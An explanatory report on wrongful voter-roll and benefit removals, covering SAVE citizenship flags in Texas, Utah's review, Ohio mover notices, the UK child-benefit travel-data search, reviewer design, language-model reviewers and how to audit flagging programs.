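| Eligible voters who respond | Cleared | Eligible voters removed | Error rate the office sees | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 60 | 24% | 8% |
| 40% | 120 | 180 | 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 60 | 240 | 6% | 26% |

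When a worse letter draws fewer replies, the flags look more accurate. If the office shortened its deadline and the response rate fell from 40% to 20%, it could report that its error rate had halved, even though it had removed 60 more eligible voters.

Silence is some evidence that a flagged voter is ineligible. Before the mailing, each flagged voter had a 30% chance of being eligible, and for those who don't reply the chance falls to 20%. That is a small change for an office about to cancel someone's registration. If a tenth of the ineligible people wrote back asking to come off the roll, the chance for those who stayed silent would fall only to 22%.

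Noncitizens also have a reason not to reply, because a signed reply could look like a confession. Brian Broderick, the USCIS official in charge of SAVE, told a conference that voters flagged as noncitizens are also referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation, according to The Texas Tribune.

### Denton County's 56 unanswered letters

The 12 citizens that The Texas Tribune counted among Denton County's 84 flagged voters make 14% the minimum error rate. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* gives a slightly different count from the county's elections director, Frank Phillips:

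| Result | Voters |
|---|---|
| Proved citizenship | 14 |
| Had marked on their registration forms that they weren't citizens | 14 |
| Lost their registration after sending no proof | 56 |

Anthony Nel, one of the 56 people who stayed silent, is a citizen. He and the 14 people who proved their citizenship make at least 15 citizens among the 84 people on the list, or 18%. If everyone else who stayed silent was also a citizen, the total would be 70, or 83%. If 40% of the citizens responded, as in the worked example, the total would be 35 (14 ÷ 0.4), or 42%.

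Phillips told The Texas Tribune his gut feeling was that most of the flagged people were citizens. He would be right if fewer than a third of the citizens had responded.

Nel's case shows how someone with good proof can still miss a deadline. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the letter came in a white envelope that he thought looked like junk mail. His passport had expired, and he missed the 30-day deadline while waiting for a new one. He could have sent a copy by email, mail or fax, but NPR reported that he preferred to show such a sensitive document in person.

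Without a passport, he would have needed his South African birth certificate and a parent's naturalization certificate. A survey cited by NPR found that 7% of adult citizens in Texas, and 12% of those under 30, lacked easy access to proof of citizenship. People who became citizens through a parent may have more trouble than average because they need a parent's documents as well as their own.

Five of the 56 letters came back as undeliverable. Texas law also requires counties to cancel a registration when the letter is returned with no forwarding address. A returned letter is some evidence that the voter has moved, but it is no evidence of whether they are a citizen.

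### How many people answer

Ohio's mailings to suspected movers give much larger numbers. In 2012, the state wrote to about 1.5 million registered voters, nearly a fifth of its roll, because they hadn't voted recently. Each letter included a prepaid reply card. Breyer (2018), in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute*, gave the results in a dissent from the Supreme Court's decision:

| Reply | Voters | Share of letters |
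|---|---|---|
| "I have moved" | about 60,000 | 4% |
| "I have not moved" | about 235,000 | 16% |
| None | more than 1 million | about 80% |

Four-fifths of the people who replied said Ohio was wrong and they hadn't moved. That share may not hold for those who didn't reply, because people who still live at the address have more reason to answer. The replies alone therefore don't show how many of the 1.5 million were still at their old address. The number would be about 590,000 if 40% of the people who hadn't moved returned the card, and about 1.2 million if 20% did.

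Breyer argued that hearing nothing from a voter "essentially proves nothing at all". The silent voters made up about 13% of Ohio's electorate, while only about 4% of Americans move out of their county each year. That comparison is a little unfair to Ohio, because old registrations build up over several years. But the low response rate is a good reason not to infer much from an unanswered card.

The majority upheld Ohio's process, which removed people only if they didn't return the card and then didn't vote for another four years, including two federal elections. Someone who threw the card away could stay registered by voting. Nel had voted in Texas's November 2025 election but still lost his registration.

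Few of the wrongly flagged voters in Wisconsin returned their postcards either. Chris McGinn, who runs Texas's association of county election officials, heard from 112 counties about their citizenship letters. He told NPR that most had relied on mailed notices and received few replies. He also said more than half of the flagged voters seemed to be inactive and had never voted, so some of their addresses may have been out of date.

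By September 2026, Texas had checked its own records and confirmed that at least 21% of the people flagged statewide were citizens (Knutson and Rice, 2026, *North Carolina sends vague letter to voters flagged by citizenship database*). The earlier survey of counties, which depended partly on replies to letters, had found just over 5%.

E-Verify, the federal check on new hires, lets workers contest a tentative flag. People should be more likely to respond when they could lose a job, but E-Verify's published error rate has the same weakness as Denton County's. USCIS counts a flag as wrong only when a worker contests it and turns out to be authorized to work, so the rate leaves out authorized workers who never contest, perhaps because their employer didn't pass on the notice.

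The government's figure of fewer than 2 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants is therefore also a minimum. If only 40% of wrongly flagged workers contested the flag, a reported rate of 2 per 1,000 would mean a true rate of 5 per 1,000.

### What states do while they wait

States that use SAVE treat flagged voters very differently:

| State | Can the voter vote before replying? | What happens without a reply |
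|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes, for 30 days | The county cancels the registration, but restores it if the voter later shows proof |
| Missouri, first lists | No | The voter stays barred until the state clears them |
| North Carolina | Yes | Nothing automatic; cancellation requires a hearing |
| Kansas | Yes, but officials set the ballot aside | The ballot might not count |
| Ohio, under its new law | No, because the board cancels promptly | The voter stays off the roll until they show proof |

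Texas Secretary of State Jane Nelson told Travis County officials that SAVE's data counted as a "strong match", but said she had told counties to treat the flags as weak matches so that they would investigate for themselves. The state didn't say what an investigation had to include, and many counties only sent the letter. Some counties decided not to remove people who didn't answer. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, told The Texas Tribune that she gave voters "many chances". So whether a citizen lost their registration by not answering depended partly on where they lived.

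Missouri's first procedure was harsher, because voters could lose the right to vote before they received a letter they could answer. A spokesperson for the secretary of state said the law allowed officials to change a voter's status during an investigation, for example into whether the voter had moved. The Texas Tribune found that the laws the spokesperson cited didn't directly address citizenship. The St. Louis city election board took no action against its flagged voters, on its attorney's advice. The state later planned to give people still on its lists 90 days to respond, three times as long as in Texas.

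In October 2026, North Carolina sent letters to 1,392 voters and set no deadline. The letter says that receiving it doesn't mean a registration has been canceled (North Carolina State Board of Elections, 2026). To prove citizenship, a voter who can't copy a document can give its number by phone, and someone who became a citizen through a parent can send proof of the parent's citizenship and of their relationship.

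The letter is less clear about whether its recipients could vote. It says the board couldn't verify their citizenship, and it includes a form for canceling their registration. A citizen could easily conclude that they had to send proof before voting. Two days after the board announced the mailing, its director, Sam Hayes, said citizens who didn't reply could still vote (Stella, 2026, *North Carolina residents who received vague letter questioning eligibility can still vote*), but some voters may have seen only the letter.

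The drawback of North Carolina's approach is that noncitizens can ignore the letter too. Hayes expected the board to try to contact people again after the election. Following up takes more work than canceling their registrations, but officials don't have to guess what silence means.

### The Dallas voter who may have been listed as dead

Domingo Garcia, the Dallas lawyer who suspects that officials listed him as dead, had voted as recently as the primary on 3 March 2026. His suspicion is unconfirmed, but if he is right, the county's own voting records might have shown that he was alive, depending on his listed date of death.

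Federal law requires a state to send a notice and wait two elections before removing a voter it suspects has moved, but not before removing one listed as dead. Yet a letter is especially useful for checking a death record, because nearly any reply that is really from the voter is enough to challenge it, without a passport or birth certificate.

If officials wrote to the roughly 6,700 living voters listed as dead in the earlier estimate and 40% replied, about 2,700 would keep their registrations. The other 4,000 or so would lose theirs if officials took silence as confirmation of death.

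### When the law requires more than a letter

Congress addressed this problem for benefits in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Under that law, an agency generally can't cut off or deny a federal benefit because of a computer match until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and give them a chance to contest it, normally for at least 30 days unless the program has its own deadline. (An agency board can waive the verification for certain information if it is highly confident that the data is accurate.)

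The Act therefore requires both a check and a notice. An agency with only an unverified match and an unanswered letter normally can't take adverse action.

These protections probably don't cover voter-roll searches. The 1988 law amended *The Privacy Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974), which, as amended, defines a matching program mainly as a computerized comparison of records for federal benefit programs. It defines those as programs that provide cash or in-kind assistance, such as payments, grants or loans, so voter registration doesn't qualify.

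The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which joined the lawsuit over the new SAVE, argued that the system falls under the Act anyway because benefits offices also use it. The government replied that the case was about voters, not benefits. It also said the Act doesn't cover searches that verify one record at a time, even though states can now upload thousands of voters at once.

The League of Women Voters (2026) answered in a joint brief with EPIC that the Act has no such exception. The Act does list other exclusions, including some for checks on individuals, which Congress wouldn't have needed if all such checks were already outside the law. This is a good argument against the government's one-record rule, but it doesn't show that voting is a benefit program. The brief also noted that three of seven agencies GAO surveyed in 2014 shared the government's reading.

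Judge Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, ruled against the new SAVE on other grounds and left the computer-matching claims undecided. The Supreme Court has since let the system operate while the case continues. Even if EPIC wins on the matching claims, voters may gain little directly, because it asked the court to make the government publish its matching agreements, not verify each flag.

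For now, much of the protection comes from the agreements states sign to use SAVE. Under the standard agreement, states agree to ask for proof of citizenship from anyone SAVE doesn't identify as a citizen, according to Sooknanan. Texas also agreed to seek "additional verification" before contacting the voter. But NPR reported that, according to DHS's privacy assessment, searches by Social Security number don't allow SAVE's second and third steps of review. If a county doesn't check other records, the letter may be the only safeguard left.

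The law is clearer about voters suspected of having moved. An Indiana law had let counties cancel a voter's registration immediately, without contacting the voter, if Crosscheck appeared to show a newer one in another state. In *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019), a federal appeals court kept that law on hold because it probably violated the National Voter Registration Act. Indiana argued that registering in another state amounted to a request to leave its roll. The court disagreed and said the state had to hear from the voter or send the notice the Act requires and wait.

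Under that ruling, election officials can still cancel the registration of someone who is flagged as having moved and doesn't answer the notice, but only after two general federal elections in which that person could have kept it by voting. Suspected noncitizens aren't guaranteed the same protection.

### Is a mistaken removal easy to undo?

Officials have a reasonable case for sending notices. A letter costs little, and the reply can provide information that no database holds. In the worked example, the letters let 120 eligible voters keep registrations they would have lost if the office had acted on the flags alone. Hayes called North Carolina's letters a "service" that could keep noncitizens from accidentally committing a crime.

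Officials also point out that they can correct mistakes. Denton County promised in its notice to immediately reinstate anyone who showed proof after the deadline. Frank LaRose makes the same argument for Ohio's new law. Reinstatement does protect someone who discovers the cancellation in March and doesn't plan to vote until November.

Restoring a registration doesn't help people who learn of the removal too late to vote. Sooknanan describes one Texas citizen who lost her registration without knowing it and had to submit new documents to restore it. Suppose 90 of the 180 eligible voters removed in the worked example try to vote in the next election, and 30 of them show proof before the polls close. The other 60 will lose their vote, even if the county restores their registrations the next morning.

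Texas was slow to correct some of its mistakes. Denton County had canceled Nel's registration by December 2025, and the state held a primary on 3 March 2026 and another election on 26 May. According to The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens ...*, the state told counties to immediately reinstate some wrongly flagged voters who had already been removed. It did so on a Wednesday in late May, apparently the 27th, the day after the second election. A citizen who didn't know their registration had been canceled in December could have missed both elections.

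The date of a mailing can matter as much as the deadline. North Carolina sent its letters about three weeks before the 3 November election, so even a 30-day deadline would have expired after the vote. If it had sent them in August with that deadline, the state would have begun cancelling registrations in September, and some citizens might not have found out until they went to vote.

The federal 90-day limit on systematic removals could prevent this, but the Justice Department argues that states may still remove people whom the federal government flags as suspected noncitizens (Knutson, 2026, *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*).

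Kansas's rule avoids some of the damage by letting a flagged voter who first hears of the problem at the polls cast a ballot, which officials review afterwards. They can count the vote if they find a naturalization record. But if they wait for the voter to send proof and treat silence as evidence against the voter, an eligible voter's ballot could still go uncounted.

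## Checks that catch false flags before action is taken

When an office needs a fact from a flagged person, another agency often already has it, and the office could look it up before sending a notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged voters, 300 were eligible, 40% of those replied to the notice, and the office wrongly removed the other 180. Suppose the office had first searched passport or driver's license files and cleared half of the eligible voters without needing a reply from them. It would then have sent notices to only 150 of them. At the same reply rate, 60 would have replied and the office would have wrongly removed 90, half as many as before.

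Checking a second source has the best evidence of any safeguard, because agencies in Texas, Utah and the UK have done it on real cases and counted the results. Researchers have also tested changes to how reviewers work, but mostly on tasks unlike those in an election or benefits office.

### Travis County's 97 names

In October 2025, Texas sent Travis County the names of 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged. According to The Washington Times, the county said the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licenses, had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them. If so, at least two-thirds of the flags were wrong.

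The county's later court brief supports a much lower number. According to Travis County (2026), 26 of the 97 people had registered to vote at DPS, which the county took to mean they had shown proof of citizenship there. Another 39, for a total of 65, had license numbers on file, which meant only that the state had already screened their records for noncitizens. When DPS looked for the documents, it had proof of citizenship for at least 11 of the 97 (11%).

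Another 20 people had registered to vote after their dealings with DPS, so they could have naturalized in between. Their license files might be as out of date as SAVE's records and couldn't settle their cases. An old green card in a license file is therefore poor evidence that a flag is correct, though a copy of a US passport is good evidence that it's false.

Texas could have made this check before sending out any names. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, told counties that her office hadn't expected it to make much difference because DPS already uses SAVE, according to Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters* (2026). Her reasoning holds for any immigration status DPS gets from SAVE, which would only repeat SAVE's mistakes. But DPS also keeps copies of the documents people bring in, and these are a second source because their errors don't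 come from SAVE.

Adkins also said that DPS had to look up each record by hand, which would have left counties less time before the March 2026 primary. Travis County waited 46 days for the DPS data, from 27 October, when it first asked the state about the problem, to 12 December. In between, DPS told the county that it didn't verify citizenship for county registrars, citing state law (The Texas Tribune, 2025). If a voter had received a letter on the day the county first asked, the 30-day deadline would have passed before the data arrived.

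Travis was the only county to request the check, although Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, had urged counties to "use all available sources", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). On 4 May 2026, the state finally asked DPS to check all 2,724 flagged voters, and DPS finished on 16 June, the Tribune reported.

If Texas had begun that six-week check in mid-October, it would have finished just before the federal 90-day limit took effect in early December. Counties would then have had to wait until after the primary to remove anyone. That would have left a few noncitizens on the roll for longer, but counties would not have canceled the registrations of citizens whose proof of citizenship was already in a state office. By September 2026, officials had confirmed that nearly 600 of the flagged voters were citizens and had referred 117 others for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds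 announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). About 2,000 flagged voters were in neither group.

### Utah's review of two million records

Utah did its checks in the opposite order. It looked in its own license files first, and used SAVE only for voters whom those files couldn't confirm. The Utah Office of the Lieutenant Governor's *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (2026) gives the results at each step:

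| Step | Records checked | Confirmed as citizens | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's license data | 2,069,640 | 1,995,829 | 73,811 |
| SAVE | 71,256 | 62,339 | 8,917 |
| Manual review | 10,718 | 5,659 | 5,059 |

(The manual review included about 2,500 records that Utah couldn't submit to SAVE because the Social Security digits were missing or badly formatted. It left out about 700 that clerks had already removed or merged.)

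The license data cleared 96% of the roll, so Utah had to run only 3% of its voters through SAVE, which confirmed the citizenship of 87% of them. The office concluded that both databases were reliable for confirming that someone was a citizen but not for showing that someone wasn't.

If Utah had treated a failure to confirm citizenship as a flag, most of the people flagged would have been citizens. Staff manually reviewed the records of 10,718 people and found that at least 53% were citizens. They identified 27 as noncitizens and another 25 as likely noncitizens, together 0.5% of those reviewed.

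Nearly all the citizens cleared at this stage had proof in one of the two databases. Staff cleared 4,657 of them through license data and 1,000 through SAVE, and only two people had to supply a naturalization certificate. Staff found the records by correcting misspelled names and mistyped birth dates, adding details from old registration forms, and checking whether the license agency had updated its files. This clerical work mattered as much as the extra data, because a second database can't help someone if the software fails to find them in it.

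No single source would have found all 27 noncitizens. SAVE had no match for six of them. Fourteen had ticked "No" beside the citizenship question on their registration forms, and election staff had registered them anyway.

That leaves 5,007 people whose status Utah couldn't determine, about 185 for each confirmed noncitizen. Most are probably citizens. On their registration forms, 2,936 gave a birthplace in the United States, and about 2,000 of the records date from more than 20 years ago, when Utah didn't require the numbers needed for the database checks. These people keep their registrations, but a new state law limits them to voting in federal races unless they send proof of citizenship. The checks greatly reduced the number of people who had to answer a letter, but a citizen who doesn't answer can still lose their vote for governor.

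The review took 13 months and required staff to examine more than 10,000 records by hand. It would also have been poor at catching mistakes in the voter's favor. If the software had matched a noncitizen's registration to a citizen's license, the first step would have confirmed it, and nobody would have had reason to check again.

### The employment check that the UK dropped

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but many don't tell HMRC. In 2024, HMRC tried using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find claimants who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

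The Home Office warned that the records couldn't establish where anyone lived. They show who was due to travel, so a family that canceled a trip could appear to have left. The pilot also used only flight records, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry could appear to still be away.

HMRC therefore had experienced staff check payroll tax records, known as Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that each claimant was still working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments and asked for proof of residence only if staff found no such signs. When it expanded the search in August 2025, it dropped this check before suspension. Ministers told UK Parliament (2025) that this was to "streamline the process". The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that experienced staff weren't available in time, and that HMRC thought the check was too complicated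 for the temporary workers who replaced them. HMRC instead moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

Problems became clear by mid-October, and HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check for families whose payments it had already suspended. The audit office compared the results as of April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
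| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Cleared after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The latest official count is slightly higher. HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases involved eligible claimants, so HMRC had wrongly suspended payments in about 61% of closed cases (Marks, 2026). The National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives the figure as "over 8000". That seems to leave out the 5,327 claimants whom the later employment check cleared, although they had lost payments too.

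Even the 14,400 figure is uncertain. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. But it also ended payments to people who didn't respond, so the 9,300 cases it counts as ineligible may include eligible families.

Keeping the employment check would have spared up to 5,327 families, but more than 8,800 eligible ones would still have lost payments for a time. PAYE records don't cover self-employed people, and they can't show that a parent without a job lives in the UK. Even in the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC also mistakenly had the rollout cover five years of travel instead of the pilot's 12 months, and another change was that many claimants had to fill in a form with more than 70 questions.

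Some errors are easier to prevent by changing the rule that flags people than by improving the review. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of the UK and come home across the open land border with Ireland, which leaves no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, of whom 744, or 90%, were eligible. It now excludes people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland from these enquiries, which takes far less work than asking each of them for bank statements.

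HMRC restarted the search in March 2026. It again begins with the employment check, now also uses ferry and rail records, and gives people a month to reply before it suspends payments. Of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible, but that share could change substantially as more cases close. In the first rollout, HMRC cleared eligible people first, so only 8% of the cases closed by November 2025 were ineligible. The share later rose to 39%.

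The employment check takes skilled staff time, but so does dealing with the people it would have cleared. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout. HMRC also estimated savings of £60 million, and the audit office encouraged it to keep trying new ways to find fraud, with better controls. Giving people a month to reply costs little by comparison. At 2026 rates, four more weeks of payments to an ineligible family with one child come to about £108.

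### Changing how reviewers work

When no second source exists, or an office can't get access to one, the office can still change what reviewers see and do. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from experiments with photographs, X-rays and simulators, so it is a weak guide to the size of the effects among election clerks.

One option is to have clerks judge a case before they see the software's verdict. This can prevent only the errors that come from deferring to the software. In Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, hiding a wrong "same person" label would have prevented only about a quarter of the errors. Judging the case first also wouldn't help a clerk whose only evidence is an outdated record.

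Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two related ones on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an office that chose its screen design by staff preference might pick a less effective one.

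Hiding the software's result from reviewers is also harder in an election office. A clerk who receives a list titled "potential noncitizens" already knows that the software flagged everyone on it. To hide this, the office would have to mix in files of voters the software hadn't flagged and pay clerks to review those too.

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first one makes at random. In the earlier example based on Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, a single reviewer approved 30 of 45 correct flags and 21 of 100 false ones. If two such reviewers both had to approve a flag and their mistakes were independent, they would approve about 20 correct flags and 4 false ones.

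Two reviewers' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a close lookalike is hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer accepts 2% of the false matches in the easier half and 40% in the harder half, for an average of 21%. Both would then accept about 8 of every 100 false flags, compared with about 4 if their mistakes were independent. If both are looking at the same out-of-date immigration record, the second reviewer might catch none of the first's mistakes.

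The reviewers also have to work separately. Skitka's pairs of students, who sat in the simulator together, made as many errors as students working alone. An office that required two approvals would dismiss more correct flags, but it could send disagreements for further checks instead of dismissing them. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, about 53 of the 145 cases in the example would need those checks, and every case would still have to be reviewed twice.

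Written reasons may help if clerks have to give them for approving a flag as well as for dismissing it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to type a correction when they rejected the AI's figure became less willing to reject it. Requiring an explanation only from clerks who disagree with the software could have the same effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but that was in a flight simulator. It would probably be most useful to ask election clerks which record, other than the flag, shows that the voter is ineligible, and many would have to answer that there is none.

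Airport software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. An election office could similarly add the files of known citizens to a list of voters flagged as noncitizens. This would show how often clerks approve false flags, which the office can't learn from complaints. Clerks would also see false flags more often.

In the earlier model, a clerk reviewing 1,000 flags, 50 of them false, approved 34 of the false ones. If the office planted 50 more false flags and the clerk adjusted to the new mix, the clerk would approve about 27 of the original 50 but would also dismiss about 16 correct flags instead of 6. The effect could be smaller in practice, since most of the methods Wolfe and colleagues tried didn't help people find rare targets.

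The planted files have to resemble real false flags. A file with a passport on top would test only whether the clerk was paying attention, and no clerk could correctly judge a file that contained only an outdated record. The office would also need a reliable way to remove the planted files before anyone canceled a real voter's registration.

### Language models as reviewers

Some organizations now use one language model to check another's work, which makes a second review much cheaper. The second model is often given the first one's account of its steps, called a procedural trace. A persuasive trace might make the reviewer careless, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Beyond Accuracy*.

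The researchers gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Each task had a correct version and a wrong version, in which the restaurant failed one requirement. The models also saw customer reviews, which always included the evidence against the wrong choice. Only the trace and the labels on the reviews changed. In the wrong versions, the most elaborate trace included a false claim that the assistant had double-checked the failed requirement.

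The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace detail. But when the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96% with the most elaborate trace. It was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so filtering by confidence would not have removed the mistakes. The two Claude models changed much less.

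In about 60% of the wrongful rejections without labels, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated that reason and, with the most elaborate trace, cut Qwen's rejections from 96% to 65%. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the model treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. Officials make the same mistake when they treat a voter whose citizenship SAVE can't confirm as a noncitizen.

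Whether this habit protects people depends on which decisions the model reviews. If it checked flags, it would dismiss too many correct ones, which might be acceptable when a false flag can stop someone from voting. If it checked clerks' decisions to clear people, it would send many eligible voters back to be investigated again. An office would have to measure both kinds of mistakes, since a single accuracy figure might not reveal either.

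The near-perfect detection rate is unlikely to carry over to voter files. In the study, the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, but the naturalization record that would expose a false flag is often missing. The study also covered only 19 restaurant tasks and had no human reviewers for comparison. A language model can make it affordable to compare a flag with a registration form, a license file and a passport record. If it is given only the record that produced the flag, it is in the same position as Daniel Kim's clerk.

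### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human review of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that decide who gets public benefits, as well as remote biometric identification, which identifies people by matching them against a database, usually at a distance and without their involvement. The Act wouldn't cover most of the voter-roll searches described here even if they took place in Europe, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

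Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

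The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter, and nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate review matters, given how little Skitka's students gained from working in pairs. But the rule doesn't require a second source, so two officers can review a match separately and still see only the same two photographs. The rule also allows EU or national law to drop the two-person requirement, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

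As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would give a benefits office that uses a high-risk system another year to prepare for duties that would otherwise already apply.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that the evidence suggests people can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the requirement makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who approved the decision when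 something goes wrong.

HMRC told the audit office that staff had made every decision to suspend payments in the UK's child-benefit search, and that it had not used automated decision-making. Human involvement still didn't stop HMRC from wrongly suspending payments to about 14,400 claimants. The staff had travel records that the Home Office had called inadequate on their own, and HMRC had removed the check that might have contradicted those records.

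Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. For a voter-roll search, this would mean testing whether clerks can recognize false flags before the state sends them any real names.

Human reviewers sometimes catch serious errors. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overruled many wrong scores, and clerks in Boone County, Missouri, recognized citizens on SAVE's list of people flagged as noncitizens. Removing these reviewers would have made things worse. But both groups had information the software lacked, so these cases are a stronger argument for giving reviewers better evidence than for requiring their signature.

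In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and argues that lawmakers should design oversight on the assumption that overseers can fail, for example by making them justify their decisions and having groups decide instead of individuals. Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 isn't its only safeguard, since the Act sets separate requirements for data quality and accuracy.

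Green's objection is strongest against rules that require only that a person approve each decision. It is much weaker against a rule like the one Congress wrote for federal benefits in 1988, which forbids adverse action until an agency has checked a second source. An agency can show whether it followed that rule by pointing to the record it consulted, which it can't do for a rule that requires reviewers to stay alert.

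## Auditing a flagging program and estimating wrongful removals

Second sources, reviewers and notices each clear some of the eligible people whom a search has wrongly flagged. An office can estimate how many will still lose their registrations by multiplying the number wrongly flagged by the share that each step fails to clear.

### From 500 false flags to 70 wrongful removals

Suppose that a roll has 5,000,000 eligible voters and that the search has a false positive rate of 0.01%, so it wrongly flags 500 of them. A second source clears 60% of the 500, leaving 200. Reviewers clear 30% of those, leaving 140. Half of the 140 answer the notice with proof, and the office removes the other 70:

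5,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 70

Each percentage has to describe the people who reach that step. Suppose half of the 500 people would answer a notice, but people with a passport answer more often than people without one. If the second source is a passport file, it will already have cleared many of the people most likely to reply. If only 35% of the remaining 140 answered, the office would remove 91 eligible people instead of the 70 expected at a 50% response rate.

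The total rises further if a safeguard repeats the error behind the flag. Reviewers who can consult only the database that produced the flag will see the same wrong entry and clear nobody. The office would then send notices to 200 eligible people and remove 100. If it also lacked the second source, it would send notices to all 500 and remove 250.

| Safeguards that work | Eligible people sent a notice | Eligible people removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
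|---|---|---|---|
| Second source, reviewers and notice | 140 | 70 | 24% |
| Second source and notice | 200 | 100 | 31% |
| Notice only | 500 | 250 | 53% |

(The last column assumes that the roll also has 250 ineligible people, and that the office finds and removes 225 of them.)

Reviewers who rely on SAVE could easily repeat its errors. Many SAVE results are based only on old Social Security data, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, so a clerk who ran the same voter through SAVE again would probably get the same record.

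All the inputs are assumptions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

| Input | Assumed | Evidence from real programs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.01% | About 0.009% for SAVE, if 22% of its flags were wrong |
| False flags that a second source clears | 60% | 27% and 38% in the UK's two child-benefit searches; 53% of the records in Utah's manual review |
| Remaining false flags that reviewers clear | 30% | 43% of mistaken mandatory labels in Allegheny County; anywhere from 0% to 86% in Michigan |
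| Wrongly flagged people who answer the notice | 50% | About 20% in Wisconsin |

The assumed rates for the second source and the notice look optimistic. If they were the UK's 38% and Wisconsin's 20%, the office would remove about 174 eligible people instead of 70. The figure for reviewers is little more than a guess.

### Measuring precision with a random sample

An office can replace some of these guesses by auditing its own flags. It draws a random sample from the full list before anyone has cleared the easy cases. For each person in the sample, it checks passport, naturalization and license records, looks for a parent's naturalization where relevant, and tries more than once to reach the person.

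The sample size depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error *E* at 95% confidence, the office needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the precision. The office doesn't know *p* yet, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 flags. If the whole list has only *N* flags, the office can divide *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*. For the 2,724 voters whom SAVE flagged in Texas, that reduces the sample to 337.

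Some cases will stay unresolved, and the office should count them separately. Suppose it investigates 337 flags and finds 170 noncitizens and 120 citizens, but can't determine the status of the other 47. Precision in the sample is then between 50%, if all 47 are citizens, and 64%, if none are. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 45% to 69%. If the office dropped the unresolved cases, it would report 59% and hide most of this uncertainty. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but resolving the 47 cases would take better investigation.

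A thorough check of a few hundred flags can reveal more than a quick check of all of them. Texas compared all 2,724 flagged voters with its license files, but about 2,000 cases remained unsettled. Even if all 117 people it referred for investigation are noncitizens, the precision of the full list could be anywhere from 4% to 79%, depending on how many of the unsettled cases are noncitizens.

The sample also has to be random. A margin of error can't show how well the four jurisdictions in Friedman and Orey's study represent the country. Complaints are an even worse sample, because most wrongly flagged people may never complain.

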